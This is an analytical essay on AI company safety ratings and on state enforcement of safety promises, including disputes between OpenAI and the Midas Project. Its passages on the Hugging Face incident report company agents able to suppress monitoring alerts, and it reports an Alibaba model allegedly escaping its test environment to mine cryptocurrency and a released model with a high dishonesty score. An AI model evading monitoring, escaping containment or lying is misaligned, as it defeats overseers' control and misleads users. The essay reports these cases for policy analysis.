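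The Future of Life Institute writes that its rating domains reflect principles in the EU Code and the G7's Hiroshima Process. The overlap is most direct in Information Sharing, where one indicator covers the EU Code and another covers reporting serious incidents to governments. The institute says Existential Safety has no explicit counterpart in the leading governance frameworks, so a company could comply with all of those frameworks and still get an F in that domain.

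Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the Code scored only slightly higher on openness than other companies in 2025, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if the developer had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

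Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data but, as LawAI points out, doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a more specific standard, under which developers disclose the five largest sources for each method of acquiring data. An official could adopt that standard as guidance so that companies know what to publish.

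But xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. It argues that information about its training data is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish this would take private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. A voluntary index avoids this problem because a company that wants to keep its data secret can do so and lose the point. If xAI's argument succeeds, some of the indicators that would be most useful in a statute may be the hardest to include in one.

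### Why a broken promise carries legal risk

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that one week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the company risked only criticism. If a developer covered by SB 53 did the same today, the state could ask a court to decide whether the exception was in the framework or the company had invented it afterwards.

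The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. To see how much this matters, the expected fine can go into the inequality for a company's decision:

**p × V + q × F > C**

As before, p × V is the gain in reputation and C is the cost of the practice. F is the fine for breaking the promise, and q is the chance of having to pay it. In the earlier invented example, a two-month delay for testing cost $400 million and brought a reputational gain of $2 million. Even if the company were certain to pay one $1 million fine, the gain and the fine would add up to only $3 million. Gallagher makes the same point with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when she wrote, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

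General consumer law can be more threatening to developers. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Whitford, 2026, *Florida first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging deception*). The suit focuses on harms to children and alleges violations of the state's law against deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. A state doesn't need a special AI law to sue for deception. Like a commitment tracker, it compares what the company told the public with what the company did.

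Under these laws, the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation in a suit it filed against OpenAI in November, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The attorney general refers to 80 known incidents. If a court counted one violation per incident, the penalty would be $200,000. If it counted one for each of a hypothetical million misled users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

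A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the policy, which SB 53 doesn't enforce. Anthropic could still be liable under deception law if it misled the public about that policy. But a rater that graded only the policy could give the company credit for commitments that officials can't enforce under SB 53.

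Making safety policies legally binding may also distort a company's judgement about its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy put great pressure on the company to declare its systems free of dangerous capabilities, since the alternative was a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The threat of a fine adds a little to this pressure, because a company that concludes its model is harmless doesn't have to provide safeguards and so can't be fined for failing to provide them.

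### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as High risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework then required safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

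OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

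The Midas Project answered that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks unaided. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that came out with the model. Gallagher adds that OpenAI announces the associated safeguards in the report's introduction but acknowledges on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

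The public documents support the Midas Project on the timing, since OpenAI explained the exception only when it needed it. They can't show whether OpenAI had always understood its framework that way. An investigator could find out from emails and drafts written before the release, but a watchdog has no power to demand them. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has settled the matter.

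In September the Midas Project made a simpler allegation, reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires, in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. It then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Three releases with four missing tiers each could count as three violations or twelve, with a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million.

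OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control. But the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows about 50 pages on alignment and on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI could argue that it had in substance assessed the risk of loss of control, though not under that name.

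The label matters, though, because each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards. Assigning one is therefore a bigger step than publishing more test results, which might be why the company didn't do it. An official can also check this allegation much more easily than the first, by looking for four numbers in a system card rather than interpreting an ambiguous sentence or measuring a model's autonomy.

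California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accused the company of misleading and endangering the public. The suit alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

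There is no sign that the Midas Project's findings led to California's suit against OpenAI, and the attack gave the state ample reason to act without them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and he calls its safety promises deceptive. The Midas Project had been comparing OpenAI's promises with its conduct since February. Within days of the disclosure in July, its founder told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's highest danger level. But a state lawyer with the same documents could have made that comparison without the group's help.

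### Whether audits would replace ratings

If the law required independent audits, there would be a good case for giving up private ratings. An auditor could enter the company, read internal messages and test the safeguards, none of which a rater can do.

A dispute between the Midas Project and Google shows how much access to a company's systems matters. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later mentioned additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on that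 model. An auditor with access to Google's systems could quickly check which model it ran on.

But an audit is only as demanding as the standard it checks against. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy. Suppose one developer makes three weak promises and keeps them all, while another makes thirty strong ones and breaks one. An auditor who checks compliance would pass the first and fail the second. SaferAI, which grades the promises themselves, would rate the second much higher, so an official would want to know both results.

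Gallagher proposes that outside bodies set the standards instead of the companies, as in financial reporting. A nonprofit writes the American accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies can't choose their own. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the AI equivalent, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Dean Ball, whom she cites as a critic of detailed rules, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because he thinks the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

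The companies may set safety standards before lawmakers do. Zvi reported in a blog post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body by early 2027. Gallagher's objection to companies writing the rules for their own audits would still apply, because all three are among the companies being rated. Outside raters could then also assess the quality of the standard.

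Mandatory disclosure also gives raters better evidence for their existing work. Companies can ignore the Future of Life Institute's survey, but SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a framework. The benefit will be small if other companies also comply with thin documents, since raters would have little to compare. It would be greater if states published the incident reports they receive. Ratings would become redundant only if auditors applied demanding standards to every developer and published enough of their findings for customers and legislators to compare companies, and SB 53 provides for none of this.

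### What an official needs from a rating

An official who bases a decision on a grade may have to defend it against the company's lawyers years later, so the definitions behind the grade have to stay the same. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time, but it lets reviewers choose the weights, so a grade could change even if the company's practices did not. If a company lost a contract or faced an investigation because its grade fell, as OpenAI's did from C+ to C, it could ask what it had done differently, and the official would struggle to answer.

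Officials would do better to start from the evidence behind the ratings than from the averaged grades, because nobody could question a reviewer about an averaged grade. Useful evidence includes the quotations SaferAI publishes and the dated copies of policies that the trackers keep. The dates matter because a company can break only the version of a policy that was in force when it released a model. California may soon be better able to examine such evidence itself. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

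Officials must also show that they are impartial, which is harder if their evidence comes from campaigners. Revanur graded OpenAI for the July index while Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was publicly disputing the company's reading of its own framework. The dispute doesn't make her grade wrong, and her expertise is a reason to have her on the panel, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly raise it. An official can rely on a quotation from a system card whoever found it.

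Finally, the company needs a chance to answer before anyone acts on the finding. Fortune updated its February story on the Midas Project's allegation the day it was published, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. An official who has already announced an investigation can't undo the damage as easily. A rater that wants officials to use its findings could let companies contest them before publication, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, and print each company's reply next to the evidence.

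## Who runs, pays for and maintains a rating

A rating project needs someone to respond when companies contest its findings, and to keep its record current so that officials can rely on it. The four projects have arranged this work differently. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) produces its index alongside campaigns on AI policy. SaferAI is a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and university researchers produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). In the table, an entry is one company's result on one indicator or criterion.

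| Project | Who does the work | Size and time of the latest edition | Contact with companies | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | One person, with help on web design | Seven companies, updated as news came in | Sent questions, got almost no replies | Specialists in AI safety |
| AI Safety Index | Institute staff and seven outside reviewers | 9 × 37 = 333 entries; 11 weeks from survey to publication | Survey, which five of nine companies answered | Newspaper readers |
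| SaferAI's December 2025 study | Four researchers did the scoring | 12 × 65 = 780 entries | Scored published frameworks only | Policymakers and other raters |
| FMTI | A team from several universities | 13 × 100 = 1,300 entries; about a year | Company reports, which seven of thirteen filed | Researchers, policymakers and company staff |

If each entry took half an hour to research and check, the institute's 333 entries would take one person about a month and the FMTI's 1,300 about four months. These estimates exclude the time needed to design the indicators and correspond with companies. One person could produce a single edition but would struggle to keep all the entries current.

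### The end of AI Lab Watch

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024, he was spending most of his time on it. He planned to keep it up to date, but he also wrote that feedback would determine whether he continued or mostly dropped it. He asked for collaborators, volunteer web developers, job offers and an institution to host the site.

In *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Akash praised people who had publicly criticised AI companies when they had little to gain by it, including Stein-Perlman and FLI. Stein-Perlman replied that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his site. He also wished that Akash thought of the work as evaluation rather than criticism, since an evaluator has to notice what companies do well. Beyond approving of the site, a host would have needed to pay him, put its name to his judgements and perhaps defend them against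 some very rich companies.

A year later he still described the site as one person's work. He rewrote the content from scratch for the relaunch in May 2025, while Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, designed the site. *I made a new safety scorecard* also introduced his second site, which covered companies' tests for dangerous abilities. He expected to add much more content to it in June and tentatively planned to cover safeguards too.

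By August, Stein-Perlman was warning in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that parts of the second site did not cover GPT-5 or recent news about xAI. He last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September, 16 weeks after announcing the relaunch. He wrote on the homepage that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

Stein-Perlman gave no reason in the notice, but his other remarks suggest that he found better uses for his time. At the launch he had pointed out that improving the site would mean giving up other work, and in June 2025 he doubted that companies' test reports had much effect on anything. He then moved to research on where donors should give. In a comment on his forum profile, he valued a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits at about $50 billion, so a researcher who contributed 1/5,000 of that would be worth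 $10 million a year. By that reckoning, a good researcher who spends a year on a website could be giving up work worth millions of dollars, even if the site costs almost nothing to run. Fatigue or a shortage of money would also fit what happened.

Nobody appears to have taken the site over, and in November 2026 Stein-Perlman still listed it in his profile as previous work.

A successor would also have had trouble continuing the scores. Stein-Perlman called them and their weights "largely judgment calls". A new owner could keep the quotations and links, but would have to guess how he would have scored a new policy or start a new series. SaferAI publishes a definition of each scoring step, which would make such a handover easier.

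Stein-Perlman also stopped maintaining the site's page on companies' lobbying in September 2025, the month he summarised it in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). The summary lists three large political funds announced that August and September. Leading the Future, which involved OpenAI executives, supposedly had more than $100 million, and two funds backed by Meta supposedly had tens of millions each. Because the page is no longer maintained, readers have to look elsewhere to learn how the funds spent the money.

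### Money and campaigning at the Future of Life Institute

FLI is much less likely to run out of money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. It can therefore pay staff to prepare an index without selling anything to the companies it grades. Elon Musk, who gave the institute $10 million in 2015, later founded xAI, one of those companies. The F that xAI received in July 2026 shows no sign that the gift influenced the institute in its favour.

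The Future of Life Institute's index could survive most staff departures. Sabina Nong leads the evidence-gathering and presents the results with Max Tegmark in a video on the index's web page. If she left, a successor would have the indicators, the survey and the old grading sheets. Tegmark would be harder to replace, because reporters quote him in most of the coverage. The institute could also end the index if it thought another project was a better use of its money, as Stein-Perlman apparently did.

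The harder question is whether a campaigning organisation can grade fairly. The Future of Life Institute calls itself an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks and steer powerful technologies to benefit humanity. It is independent of the companies, but it has strong opinions about what they should do. Its July 2025 report lists its policy team's address as the contact. Axios reported that when the new grades came out a year later, Tegmark said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

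Low grades help the institute's case for binding rules, since voluntary safety measures would look adequate if every company earned an A. Outside reviewers choose the grades, which is a partial safeguard, but the institute picks the reviewers and its staff select the companies, indicators and evidence. SaferAI's scores are low too, but it shares evidence with the institute and grades against a deliberately demanding standard, so its results don't settle whether the institute is too harsh.

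One indicator shows the conflict clearly. The index gives companies credit for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute itself promoted. With equal weights, this indicator makes up 1/60 of the total, so the difference between an F and an A on it is

**4.0 / 60 ≈ 0.067**

That is a small part of the scale, but it is larger than the margins by which OpenAI missed a C+ and Anthropic missed a B- in July 2026.

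The institute can fairly argue that a company's position on superintelligence is relevant to how it will handle the risk. A company that signed the statement would at least have said publicly that it accepts a limit. But any campaign group could use the same argument to justify giving companies points for agreeing with it. The institute could publish each company's total with and without this indicator, so that readers who disagree with the statement can still use the index. It could also let an outside body choose the indicators on policy positions.

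Dropping the campaigns altogether would make it harder to get press attention. The institute's name and press contacts help the index get coverage, and outlets including NBC News and the LA Times covered the July 2025 edition, according to the Future of Life Institute. A new organisation with no opinions on AI policy would have to attract that attention without an established name or contacts.

### Conflicts at SaferAI and the universities

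SaferAI is closer to the companies in one respect, because it helped G42 write the safety framework that it later graded. A rater that does this has to judge its own advice, and by giving a low score it would admit that the advice was poor or that the company ignored it. SaferAI disclosed its role, but it could also have left G42 out of the ranking or had an outside reviewer score the company.

This conflict does not directly affect the AI Safety Index, since FLI doesn't grade G42. But SaferAI supplies evidence for the index's Safety Frameworks domain. If SaferAI advised another company that FLI grades, the conflict could affect a second rating that readers believe is separate. Each rater should therefore disclose its suppliers' ties to companies as well as its own.

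SaferAI would probably lose more than a larger organization would if its founder, Siméon Campos, left. He introduced the ratings, speaks about them to the press and was the lead author of the account of risk management on which the 65 criteria are based. Others could use the written criteria to repeat the December study, but someone would still have to decide how to revise the criteria as practices change.

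A university team can expect to lose members as students graduate and researchers move to other jobs. Companies that build AI models are among the most likely employers. The FMTI has already changed lead authors, from Rishi Bommasani in 2024 to Alexander Wan in 2025. Kevin Klyman worked on both editions and could pass on how the team had interpreted difficult indicators.

One of the 2025 edition's authors joined Google in October 2025. The paper discloses the move and states that the scores were already final, so the author did not score Google while employed there. But people usually discuss a job for weeks or months before they start it, and the scoring may have overlapped with those discussions. The result shows no obvious sign of favour, since Google lost six points in that edition and finished in the middle. A stronger rule would require researchers to stop scoring a company and its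 close competitors as soon as they begin to discuss a job there.

University researchers get more credit for a new finding or method than for repeating last year's measurement, so they have some reason to redesign an index each time. Each redesign makes scores harder to compare between editions, as the FMTI's 2025 redesign did. A funder who wants a reliable series of results could pay separately for the repetition, on condition that the team score a core set of old indicators in every edition.

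### Donations from employees of rated companies

A rater that refuses money from AI companies can still depend on them financially. Many AI safety nonprofits rely on a few donors, some of whose wealth may come from the industry. Stein-Perlman wrote on his profile page that he hoped Anthropic employees would fund all the best nonprofit opportunities once they could sell their shares.

For a rater, such donations would be awkward even if no donor ever mentioned a grade. Anthropic has led the AI Safety Index in every edition, and readers would reasonably question any rater that placed it first while relying on its employees' money. Suppose a rater has a budget of $1 million and ten Anthropic employees give $60,000 each. Each provides 6% of the budget, but together they provide 60%. A disclosure rule that applied only to donors above 10% would miss all ten. Raters should therefore group donors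 by employer and add up their donations.

Donors who still own shares in a rated company also have a financial interest in its grade, because a low grade could drive away customers and reduce the value of the shares that would fund their next donation. Most current grades probably affect company values too little for this to matter, but it would matter more if a large buyer started to require a minimum grade.

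Funders can also discourage criticism without asking anyone to hold back. Akash argued that people had weaker cultural and economic incentives to criticise AI companies than to stay silent or praise them. Stein-Perlman disagreed at least in part. He was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety work, liked good criticism of the companies, though he declined to comment on how others perceived it. Both could be right, since applicants may keep quiet if they wrongly believe that a funder dislikes criticism.

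Stein-Perlman recommended The Midas Project to donors partly because it had a small funding gap and took no industry money. Independence from industry money is particularly important for a watchdog that accuses companies of breaking the law, because a company may first respond by asking who funded the accusation. But a small budget leaves a watchdog poorly prepared for a lawsuit.

### What access to companies costs

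A rater that asks companies for information depends on their willingness to answer, and those that do answer may stop if the rater offends them. A company can also answer only the questions that suit it, or give the rater confidential material that readers can't check.

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows both sides of this bargain. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine what its agents had done. A comment on Stein-Perlman's profile page, posted on behalf of a friend, attributes the resulting disclosures largely to good people at OpenAI and to the two nonprofits' good relationship with the company. The comment compares this with an incident at Alibaba, where a model allegedly escaped its test environment and started mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba devoted a few sentences to it in a long research paper, then issued a reassuring statement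 that contradicted the paper, and the public soon lost interest.

But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Another comment on the same page complains that the investigators could examine only activity from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had started earlier and continued later. It also says the investigators were limited to seven questions and had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. If this is right, they could report accurately on that week but couldn't establish whether it was typical. A rater would have to consider these limits before giving OpenAI credit for openness.

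Grading from public documents avoids these negotiations. SaferAI could score all twelve frameworks in December 2025 without needing permission or replies from the companies. This approach suits critics who expect to be unwelcome and small projects without the standing to get answers.

A team that searched only existing documents in 2024 would not have obtained the new information that companies disclosed in response to the FMTI's requests. It also would not have had company staff to correct its mistakes or explain why a subject was missing.

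A rater can depend less on the companies it rates by accepting only answers that it may publish. Companies then can't earn a better grade with material that nobody else can see, and readers can tell which companies refused to answer. However, the rater misses any information that a company will share only in private.

A company should be able to tell a rater that it has misread a document, with the company's evidence on the record, but not to negotiate its grade. If a company argues that a C would be bad for morale and gets a C+, its contact with the rater has damaged the rating. The rater can guard against this by logging every change it makes after hearing from a company, along with the reason.

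### What each route needs from an institution

The routes place competing demands on a rater. A campaign group can attract attention with a harsh comment but make company staff less willing to talk. A rater that protects its contacts may hesitate to publish the finding journalists most want. Officials need definitions that stay fixed for years, but a rater that never revises its indicators will miss new dangers, such as AI agents escaping from their test environments.

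Several organizations could divide the work, with one keeping the archive, another questioning companies, and a third turning the results into a public grade. The AI Safety Index already uses evidence collected by others, but the end of AI Lab Watch left the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, with more of the work. Raters that rely on a common record should help pay to maintain it.

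| Route | What the institution needs | Closest current example | Main weakness of that example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | A recognised name, press contacts and money for regular editions | The Future of Life Institute | It gives credit for supporting a statement it promoted |
| Direct engagement with company staff | Contacts inside companies, time to answer them, and rules on jobs, gifts and confidential material | The FMTI team | Six of thirteen companies filed no report in 2025 |
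| Tracking for researchers | Paid upkeep, dated archives, and a second person who can take over | SaferAI, for its published quotations and reasons | It covers frameworks at one date, not changes between editions |
| Use by lawmakers and regulators | Stable definitions, a right of reply, and published rules on funding and conflicts of interest | The FMTI, for letting companies contest their scores | It changed many of its indicators in 2025 |
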